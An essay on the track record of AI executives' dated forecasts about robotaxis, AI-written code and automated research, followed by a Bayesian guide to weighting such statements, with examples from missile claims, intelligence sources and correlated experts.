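In December 2015 Musk expected complete autonomy in about two years. In April 2019 he expected a million robotaxis in fifteen months at most. Tesla first carried passengers without a supervisor in the car in January 2026, and then only in a few vehicles. Even if that counts as success, both waits were about five times as long as he had said. In January 2025 he promised unsupervised rides by June, five months away, and they took twelve months. Multiplying that forecast by five would have given a date in early 2027, a year too late.

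Musk has done better with dates only weeks or months away and with steps that Tesla controlled. In June 2025 he named the day a car would drive itself from the factory to a customer, and Tesla met that date. In January 2026 he said production of the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, would start in April, and it did, though very slowly. He was also right that robotaxis were coming. By October 2026 Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than 3.3 million miles unsupervised, and its rival Waymo was giving over 500,000 paid rides a week.

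Musk's dates for general AI have moved in much the same way. In an April 2024 interview he gave two deadlines. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes the one in the table. BusinessLIVE (2024) quotes him as expecting AI smarter than the smartest human "next year, within two years", which could mean the spring of 2026. In 2025, according to Taylor's list, he said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure", the phrase he had used about robotaxis six years earlier. Taylor rated the 2024 forecast "mostly false" rather than false because AI's abilities are too uneven to compare easily with a person's.

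### Ninety percent of which code?

Amodei made his forecast about programming at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, shows that he did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it. He added that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how it should fit together.

Whether the forecast came true depends heavily on how AI-written code is counted. In autumn 2025 The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot to assess the forecast, and it answered "Grade: F", using shares drawn from industry surveys. In January 2026, Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool, had written no code himself for more than two months. Google has published its own figures since 2024, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*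 gave a measured share for May 2026. In the table, "merged" code means code that engineers have added to a company's shared codebase.

| Code counted | Date | AI's share | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All companies, code that reaches production | Autumn 2025 | 20–25% | Chatbot's reading of surveys |
| All companies, all code | Autumn 2025 | About 40% | Chatbot's reading of surveys |
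| Google, new code | April 2025 | Over 30% | Google |
| Google, new code | Early 2026 | About 50% | Google |
| Anthropic, merged code | October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| Anthropic, all useful code, including scripts used once | October 2025 | Nearer 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |
| Anthropic, merged code | May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| Cherny's own code | January 2026 | 100% | Cherny |

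By the September 2025 deadline, the forecast was wrong about the industry, wrong about Google and probably wrong about merged code at Anthropic. Redwood Research's estimate of 50 percent is less solid than a published measurement because it rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. Redwood expected the 90 percent mark to take 9 to 15 months instead of three to six. Anthropic's figure of over 80 percent came after 14 months. That figure is conservative because the company can't trace every line Claude wrote, and other software, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines. The forecast was therefore too early by something like eight months, a far smaller error than Musk's.

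Redwood Research also estimated how much credit a sceptic deserves. It took "three to six months" to mean a 65 percent chance of success within six months, which leaves 35 percent for failure. A sceptic who had given failure a 75 percent chance would have given the actual outcome about twice that probability. Forecasters call such a doubling one bit, which is a small but real gain from one question.

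Amodei's later statements about the forecast hurt his credibility more than the miss itself. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, another chief executive, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant all of the company's code, he replied "on many teams". Journalists reported the first answer. Early in 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had happened "at least at some places", and called it a very weak criterion (transcript in Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Anthropic has since explained that its leaders' figures of 90 percent or more include scripts and experimental code.

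He was right that the criterion is weak. Suppose programmers write 100 lines a day, and AI then adds 900 lines a day that nobody would otherwise have written. AI's share is 90 percent, but the programmers still write as much as before. The blogger John Gruber saved the forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) he called it "facile" more than wrong, because much of the new code belongs to apps and services that would not otherwise have existed.

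Anthropic's own numbers suggest something similar. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of that, the remaining 20 percent is 1.6 times the old output. Some of that remainder came from other software, so engineers may well have written less by hand, but not 80 percent less. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Staff on its research teams estimated their gain at about four times, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

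### OpenAI's research intern

A dated statement can be a forecast, a target or a promise, and the difference matters. A defence minister who thinks a missile has a 60 percent chance of flying by June has made a forecast. If the minister orders the engineers to fly it by June, that is a target. Telling the air force that it will have the missile by June is a promise, and the air force can complain if the missile is late. Forecasts made at 60 percent should fail four times in ten. A manager may set a target that has only a 30 percent chance of being met because it makes people work harder. Listeners who treat such a target as a forecast will expect the result too soon, even though nobody has misled them.

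OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern shows how easily people confuse targets with forecasts. On 28 October 2025 Altman said in a livestream that it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. In a post the next day, reproduced by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, he referred to "internal goals" and warned, "We may totally fail at this goal". A reporter for The Information who had watched the same livestream described a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

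OpenAI declared its research intern goal met on 6 September 2026, based on its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. People still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

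Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes and relies on another AI system's classifications. These tasks are also shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition. Agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex, so people probably had to step in at least as often on longer ones.

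This doesn't show that OpenAI missed its goal. It would be quite normal for a human intern to need correcting at least once on half of their day-long tasks, and OpenAI published a number that made its achievement look smaller. But nobody had agreed beforehand on what an intern must do. Altman's post described an intern running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (AI chips), which the September definition doesn't mention. In between, the news aggregator Particle.news described the planned intern as "autonomous" in a summary titled *OpenAI Unveils Roadmap to Build a Fully Automated AI Researcher*, whereas OpenAI later wrote "under human direction". A summary is weak evidence of what OpenAI said in the spring, so the goal may have changed less than the wording suggests.

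Setting a target can help a company reach it, because the company also assigns people and chips to it. In January the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. OpenAI's target was therefore useful evidence of where it would spend its money, even before anyone knew whether the system would work.

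Companies can also redefine a vague target to fit their results. Suppose a company could reasonably define "intern" in three ways, and its chances of meeting those definitions by the deadline are 30, 50 and 80 percent. If it can choose the definition after seeing the results, it has at least an 80 percent chance of announcing success. This can happen without cheating, because engineers who have worked towards a deadline for a year naturally notice what their system can do and describe the goal in those terms.

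The second target remains a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and OpenAI reported "strong progress" towards it in September. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying that the company wants to reach that point and "define what that means" instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. OpenAI now describes a researcher that works "under human supervision". Forecasters using the 2028 date should choose a test for it now, such as whether the system can pick a research question, answer it without help and convince outside experts that the answer is right.

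### Late software

Software companies were missing announced dates long before the current forecasts of AGI. The industry calls a product that has been announced but not delivered "vaporware". In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao compared announced and actual release dates for a sample of personal-computer software from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, and asked whether the delays were honest mistakes. In their model, a company can gain from announcing a product too early, because a rival that expects strong competition may stay out of the market. The pattern of delays suggested that some companies were doing this on purpose.

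Honest optimism also makes software late, and an outsider usually can't tell it from deliberate exaggeration in a single case. This may not matter much for predicting when a product will arrive, since either way it tends to arrive later than announced. The difference matters more when a company's incentives change, because a company that exaggerates to keep rivals away should become more accurate once it has none, while an honestly optimistic company will go on being late. AI developers have plenty of rivals, and an announced date could discourage investors from backing a newcomer. But the study covered products for sale, and a research goal such as OpenAI's intern has no release day when customers would notice its absence.

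### Insiders and outsiders

Outside forecasters have also made mistakes in both directions. The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small group that included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. The group's own review, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a step the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take about 37 months.

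That 65 percent depends on how the group combined its results. It averaged over categories, because 7 of its 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. A plain average over all 15 gives 75 percent, and the median is 84. The individual results varied widely:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks that OpenAI later found to be flawed, rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5.
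- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

Other forecasters also overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated revenue. Participants in a survey on what AI would do in 2025 expected a SWE-bench score of 88 percent by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81 percent. They expected the leading companies' combined revenue to be about half of what it was. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been "somewhat too bullish" about benchmarks and "much too bearish" about revenue.

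Amodei may have made the second mistake himself. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year, reaching $9–10 billion at the end of 2025. He told Patel he would guess that growth would slow in 2026, saying the curve "bends somewhat". At the old pace, annualised revenue would have reached about $36 billion by the end of July. Reuters reported in August, citing one unnamed source, that it had passed $65 billion. If that is right, growth had sped up, and Amodei's guess will be right only if annualised revenue ends the year below roughly $95 billion.

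The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In the 2025 survey, by contrast, respondents overestimated progress on a benchmark. The two surveys drew on different groups. People who volunteer for a survey about next year's AI scores probably follow the field closely and expect a lot from it, while the institute recruits a broader panel. The period also matters, because in 2026 AI systems quickly reached high scores on several tests that had looked hard in 2025.

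Nobody has fairly compared insiders' and outsiders' forecasts on the same questions. The closest thing to a long record of outside forecasts is the annual State of AI Report, which has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018. It rates 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong, a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for the partly correct ones. These rates mean little without knowing how hard the questions were, and they rely on the report's own grading.

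### Do company leaders know more, or just have more to gain?

The best argument for listening to AI leaders is that they have information outsiders lack. OpenAI was using a version of its Astra model more than a month before customers could. Leaders also know how many chips they have ordered and whether the latest training run is going well. They can point to a decent record on the broad trend. Amodei says that he and his colleagues expected in 2019 that within five years AI models would help people to code and earn billions of dollars, when most people thought this absurd. Outsiders who dismissed such claims as salesmanship made a larger mistake than those who believed them. Amodei also told Patel that progress over the previous three years had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is wide compared with his forecast that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter"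 is probably two or three years away.

The dispute over Anthropic's code is the best argument against the view that access makes leaders accurate. If it did, they should be most accurate about their own company today. Amodei had better access than anyone to Anthropic's code, yet he gave Benioff a figure that was probably far too high for the company as a whole. Redwood Research concluded that his offhand remarks deserve little trust when he has a reason to exaggerate. It does believe precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, because more people check them.

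The wish to excite people doesn't fully explain these forecasts either. OpenAI had every reason to promise investors great discoveries in 2026, but it promised only very small ones.

Because chips are expensive, a company's orders can help show whether its leaders believe their forecasts or are using them to sell. A moderate order doesn't prove insincerity, though. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying more computing power if such powerful systems were so close. The question is reasonable, since a company that expects enormous revenue in two years should order chips now. But a company that borrows heavily for a breakthrough in 2027 could go bankrupt if it comes in 2028, so even a leader who thinks 2027 is likely has reason to buy less.

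AI leaders' advantage probably shrinks quickly as they forecast further ahead. Schrittwieser was forecasting less than a year ahead, on a trend that his own company was extending, and his forecast came true early. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Access to unreleased models helps leaders much less in forecasting several years ahead, but they have just as much to gain from optimism.

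Anthropic's 2025 forecast will soon provide a harder test. The company wrote that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. It expected these systems to be able to use any software a person can and to work alone on complex tasks for days or weeks. More than a year before the deadline, Redwood Research worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit it if the forecast failed, but the description is specific enough for outsiders to judge for themselves.

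## How much should a statement change a timeline?

AI leaders' dates have mostly been too early, but a forecaster who ignored all of them would have thrown away useful evidence. Four steps help a forecaster give a statement the weight it deserves:

1. Choose the capability and the milestone stage, and write down how probable they are before hearing the statement.
2. Estimate how probable the statement is if the capability has reached that stage, and how probable it is if the capability has not.
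3. Divide the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio, and multiply the odds by it.
4. Look for an independent check, which will often matter more than the statement.

All the probabilities in the examples that follow are invented for illustration.

### A minister says that a missile works

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance, or odds of one to four, that a country's new missile works reliably. The defence minister then announces that it does. The forecaster thinks the minister would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.45 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become one to two and the probability rises to 33 percent.

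The forecaster would have learned more if the minister had given the annual defence speech without mentioning the missile. A minister with a working missile would rarely miss the chance to mention it, so the probability of silence is only 0.1 if the missile works, compared with 0.55 if it doesn't. The claim doubles the odds that the missile works, but silence would divide them by 5.5 and cut the forecaster's estimate to about 4 percent.

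The forecaster can check these figures against each other. Before the speech, the chance of a claim is 54 percent (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45). The estimate therefore has a 54 percent chance of rising to 33 percent and a 46 percent chance of falling to 4 percent, which average to the original 20 percent. If the estimate would rise whatever the minister did, at least one of the likelihoods must be wrong.

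Now suppose foreign radar operators watch a series of test launches. The missile would pass with probability 0.8 if it works reliably and 0.04 if it doesn't, a ratio of 20. A pass alone raises the estimate from 20 to 83 percent, and a pass combined with the minister's claim raises it to 91 percent. But if the minister spoke only because he had seen the same launches succeed, his claim adds no further evidence and the estimate should stay at 83 percent.

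The probability that the minister would make a false claim is the hardest number to estimate, partly because a missile that doesn't work could belong to a programme that is close to success or to one that barely exists. If these are equally likely, and the minister would make the claim with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, the average is 0.45. But if satellite photographs have already shown a large programme, only the first case remains, and the ratio falls from 2 (0.9/0.45) to about 1.1 (0.9/0.8).

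Zlotnick describes the same problem in warnings of war. Suppose a large country threatens a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. By then, analysts have ruled out the possibility that it means no harm. The troop movements fit an attempt at intimidation almost as well as an invasion, so they hardly change the odds, although they will look like an obvious warning if an invasion follows.

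### Five officials who read the same briefing

Suppose five officials, including the minister, say that the missile works. If each had investigated it separately, the forecaster could double the odds five times, which would raise the probability from 20 to 89 percent. If all five are repeating one briefing, the forecaster can double the odds only once, which raises the probability to 33 percent.

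Officials' evidence often overlaps only in part. *Tell Me Why* (2025), a paper about experts who report one after another, models each expert's evidence as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio and gives every pair of experts the same correlation, ρ. It follows from this model that n equally strong statements are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the five officials, this gives the following results.

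| Correlation between officials | Equivalent number of independent statements | Probability that the missile works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 36% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% |

Adding more officials soon stops helping if their judgments are correlated. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) shows that a large group of experts whose judgments have correlation ρ provides at most as much information as 1/ρ independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand officials would count as no more than two independent ones and could not raise the estimate above 50 percent.

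The forecaster has to guess how correlated the statements are. According to *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021), knowing that sources share an origin doesn't rule out any degree of correlation between them. One official may repeat the briefing word for word, while another adds something learned on a visit to the factory. It therefore helps to ask what each official is relying on. *Tell Me Why* finds that experts' explanations add nothing if their evidence is completely separate or identical, but are useful when it partly overlaps.

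If nobody will explain whether the statements rest on the same evidence, a cautious forecaster can count only the strongest one and ignore the rest. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) lists more refined rules for combining evidence that may overlap. But a forecaster who treats every agreement as repetition will sometimes discard independent confirmation.

A reader who distrusts the officials still needs to estimate how far their evidence overlaps. Research summarised in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) treats dependence between experts as a separate question from each expert's reliability. Five honest and competent officials who have all read the same accurate briefing still provide only one piece of evidence.

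People often give repeated claims from one source almost as much weight as claims from separate sources, even when they can see the overlap. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), 240 people read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, another read four that all cited the same expert, and a third read only one optimistic article. Every group also read one pessimistic article. On a 100-point scale, the group whose articles shared an expert was only 2 points less confident that the economy would improve than the group with four experts, a difference small enough to be chance. The group that read one optimistic article was 13 points less confident than the shared-expert group. Most participants could identify the experts afterwards, so poor memory doesn't explain the result.

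Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, used numerical tasks with a calculable right answer. In one task, four computers gave estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Participants saw the first estimate, and then its average with each of the others: 10.5, 11 and 6. Someone who averages these four messages gets 9.88, because the first computer's estimate counts several times. The median participant scored 0.68 on a scale where 0 means the right answer and 1 means full double-counting (reported in the appendix). With only two messages, the median fell to zero. Most participants also answered correctly when they saw the overlapping and independent versions of the task together.

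Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found that people lowered their trust in several sources when they learned that all of them came from the same poor school. Participants were explicitly told about the connection, which may explain why they did better than the newspaper readers. A forecaster can get some of the same benefit by drawing a simple diagram of who told whom before multiplying ratios.

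### A company announces a target for 2028

Many statements are about dates, so the forecaster needs a likelihood for each possible date. Suppose an AI developer announces that it aims to have an automated software engineer by 2028. The forecaster defines this as a system that completes eight out of ten month-long projects without help, as judged by outsiders. For each year, the forecaster then estimates how probable the announcement would be if the system arrived that year.

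| Year the system arrives | Probability before | Probability of the announcement | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2028 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2029 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Later | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

The forecaster gets the last column by multiplying the two before it, which gives 0.06, 0.12, 0.09 and 0.03, and then dividing each product by their sum, 0.3, so that the probabilities add up to one. The target makes 2028 more likely and a later arrival less likely, but it leaves a 40 percent chance that the company will miss its date.

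These likelihoods assume that the company chose its target on the basis of what it knows about its progress. It might instead have chosen 2028 because a rival did, or because it was raising money. The forecaster can allow for this with a reliability weight, a number from 0 to 1 for how far to treat a statement as informative rather than as noise. If the weight is w, the likelihood for each year becomes

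w × (informed likelihood) + (1 − w) × (flat likelihood)

The flat likelihood is the chance that a company would announce 2028 if its choice had nothing to do with its progress, so it is the same for every year. With a weight of 0.5 and a flat likelihood of 0.3, the four likelihoods become 0.3, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.225. The final probabilities are 0.2, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.15, halfway between the original forecast and the full update.

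The result is exactly halfway only because the flat likelihood equals the overall probability of the announcement. If almost every uninformed company would name 2028, making the flat likelihood 0.9, the same weight would move the forecast only a quarter of the way, to a 0.325 chance of a 2028 arrival. A date that most uninformed companies would name is therefore weaker evidence than an unusual date from an equally reliable company.

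Philosophers have used similar mixtures to model witnesses. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) compare two of these models in *Formal models of source reliability*. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, with a fixed chance of saying yes. In Erik Olsson's model, a source can also be a systematic liar, whose statements are informative because the listener can infer the opposite.

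A company that has always delivered exactly a year late is similarly informative. The forecaster should move its dates back a year instead of giving them less weight. A 2028 target then points to 2029, and the likelihoods might be 0.15, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The final probabilities would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. However, few speakers are so consistent. Multiplying Musk's predicted waiting times by five would have worked for two of his self-driving forecasts but badly overshot on a third.

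The forecaster also has to avoid discounting a statement twice. In the missile example, the 0.45 already allows for the minister's motive to boast. Applying a weight of 0.5 as well would discount his statement again for the same motive.

### What weight should different statements get?

The ranges in this table are proposals based on cases from the weapons and AI records. They reflect both what listeners could have known at the time and how the claims turned out.

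| Kind of statement | Weight | Main case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A test that foreigners can detect | 0.8–0.95 | The Soviet ICBM flight, 1957 |
| A precise score on a named test | 0.7–0.9 | OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 score for Astra, 2026 |
| An admission that could harm the speaker | 0.6–0.8 | OpenAI on monitoring Astra's reasoning, 2026 |
| A target within a year, with money behind it | 0.4–0.6 | OpenAI's research intern, 2025 |
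| Production or entry into service | 0.2–0.5 | Khrushchev's "serial production", 1959 |
| A date for a rival's weapon | 0.1–0.4 | Netanyahu on Iran, 1992 |
| A leader's promise more than a year ahead | 0.1–0.3 | Musk's million robotaxis, 2019 |
| A denial the speaker would make anyway | 0–0.1 | Iraq's weapons declaration, 2002 |

The Soviet Union told the truth about its 1957 missile flight, and other governments have usually been right when they announced a large test. An announcement's weight as evidence should still be below 1, because instruments abroad did not detect the tests that India announced on 13 May 1998.

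OpenAI's score was also correct, but the high weight applies only to the score, not to any broader ability a reader might infer from it. OpenAI's admission about monitoring gets a little less weight because OpenAI did the measuring, but still much more than a boast.

OpenAI assigned staff and chips to its research intern target, but there was no agreed definition of what an intern must be able to do, so its statement about the target should get a weight not much above the middle of the scale.

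Khrushchev's claim about serial production should change a timeline less, because he made it while pressing the West over Berlin. The range is wide because Russia's Avangard glider entered service as announced, but its Sarmat missile did not.

Netanyahu's warning gets little weight because Israel had limited access to Iran's programme and a strong interest in alarming its allies. Such warnings still deserve some weight, because forecasters had at least suspected every country that eventually built a bomb. Musk had better access to Tesla's programme than Israel had to Iran's, but by April 2019 he had already missed his earlier date for full autonomy.

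Iraq's denial was essentially true, but it gets almost no weight because a reliability weight doesn't measure whether a statement turned out to be true. If the same government had led inspectors to a hidden stockpile, that admission would have deserved a high weight.

A good record or a high Admiralty Code letter for the source supports choosing a number near the top of the range, while a long chain of messengers supports a lower one. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on intelligence from human sources, suggests multiplying together the reliabilities of the links. If engineers brief a general, who briefs an adviser, who briefs the minister, and each link preserves 80 percent of the information, about half of it reaches the minister.

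### When does a wrong weight matter?

How much a wrong weight matters depends on how strong the statement would be if it were fully reliable. This table compares the 2028 target with a much stronger claim about a capability that the forecaster thinks is 20 percent likely to exist. An informed speaker would make the stronger claim with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false. An uninformed speaker would make it with probability 0.5 whether it were true or false.

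| Weight | Chance that the software engineer arrives by the end of 2028 | Chance that the stronger claim is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 52.5% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 57.5% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 70% |
| 1 | 60% | 83% |

For the target, even the worst possible choice of weight changes the answer by only 10 percentage points. Two forecasters who disagree about whether the company deserves 0.4 or 0.6 will get answers 2 points apart, and would do better to discuss the original probabilities. For the stronger claim, raising the weight from 0.9 to 1 changes the answer by 13 points, so the largest mistake here is to treat a good source as a perfect one.

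Detail can lead people to make that mistake. Curveball, the Iraqi defector who made up a story about mobile weapons laboratories, gave his German handlers a very detailed account. *From Unreliable Sources* argues that the intelligence services believed him partly for that reason. But a detailed story from a single source should start with a lower probability, because more things have to be true at once. Detail strengthens a story mainly when a second, independent source gives the same details, and no such source backed up Curveball's account.

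### Can anyone measure the weights?

A statement can be weighted by how many of the speaker's past claims were true, but most speakers have made too few comparable claims to give a precise rate. If seven out of ten were true, the speaker's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. *From Unreliable Sources* adds that a rival could deliberately build a good record with many true but trivial reports before telling one important lie. The record may be almost no help in judging a claim unlike any the speaker has made before.

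A success rate also leaves out the claims a speaker could have made but didn't. Suppose one ministry has 20 weapons programmes, of which 10 work. It claims success for nine of the working ones and four of the others. Nine of its 13 claims are true, or 69 percent, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.4, or 2.25. A second ministry has 13 programmes, of which nine work, and claims success for all of them. Its success rate is also 69 percent, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so its claims are no evidence that a programme works. To tell the two ministries apart, a forecaster needs a list of failed and unannounced programmes, which governments and companies rarely publish.

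The claim can also change how far we trust the speaker. In the Bovens and Hartmann model, the likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.45 fit a minister who has a 45 percent chance of being reliable and who, if unreliable, claims success about 82 percent of the time. After the claim, the chance that the missile works rises from 20 to 33 percent, while the chance that the minister is reliable falls from 45 to 17 percent. This happens because an unlikely claim is some evidence for what it asserts and some evidence that the speaker can't be trusted.

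The forecaster should start from the lower figure for the minister's reliability when the minister next speaks on another subject, but not use it to judge the missile claim again. That would count the claim's implausibility twice and lower its probability from 33 to 24 percent. Zlotnick saw a similar risk in the case of Cuba in 1962, where analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to send missiles had trouble believing refugees who said they had seen them.

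Researchers disagree about whether agreement between sources should raise trust in them. In the study by Madsen and colleagues, participants trusted a source less after it supported an unlikely claim, then more as other sources agreed, as the Bovens and Hartmann model predicts. *From Unreliable Sources* calls this kind of inference a fallacy and warns that adversaries exploit it by creating several false sources that support each other. The inference is sound if the sources are independent, so a forecaster should trace where each source got its information before trusting it more. Even then, Merdes and colleagues conclude from simulations that neither model they tested solves the basic problem of learning how reliable a source is from its own reports.

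The weights are therefore likely to remain judgements, but averaging several people's weights can reduce the effect of individual errors. They should write down their weights before discussing them, because *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) shows that discussion can make experts' forecasts correlated, which changes how useful their average is.

How to combine forecasters' answers depends on how much of their evidence they share. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of two experts who each see a coin flip and report a probability of two thirds. If they saw the same flip, the combined answer should also be two thirds. If they started from even odds and saw different flips, it should be four fifths. Forecasters who have all read the same company announcement are closer to the first case, so a plain average of their answers is sensible. If one of them has also tested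 the company's model, the others should hear the test result and update on it, because averaging would give too little weight to the best evidence in the group.
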